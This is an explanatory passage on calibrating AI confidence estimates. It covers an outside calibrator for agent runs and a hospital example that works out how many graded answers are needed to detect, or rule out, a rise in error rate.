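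A scaling map is easier to audit than a model's reasons for doubt, but refitting it takes graded answers, which aren't available at first in a new situation. Graded answers are even harder to get for agents, because each one requires a complete run and often a person to grade it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes an outside calibrator meant to reduce the need for new labels. The calibrator uses features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were, and the paper reports that it improved confidence estimates on new tasks without retraining.

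Detecting a large failure takes fewer labels than correcting it. In the hospital example, suppose a pharmacist checks ten of the answers the system sent out, and the hospital raises an alarm if two or more are wrong. At the intended error rate of 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 9%. After the scale failure, when 27.5% are wrong, the chance of an alarm is about 81%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the pharmacist would need to check 59 answers and find no mistakes. Even if the true error rate were 2%, 59 answers would contain no mistakes only about 30% of the time, so the hospital would usually need a larger sample.
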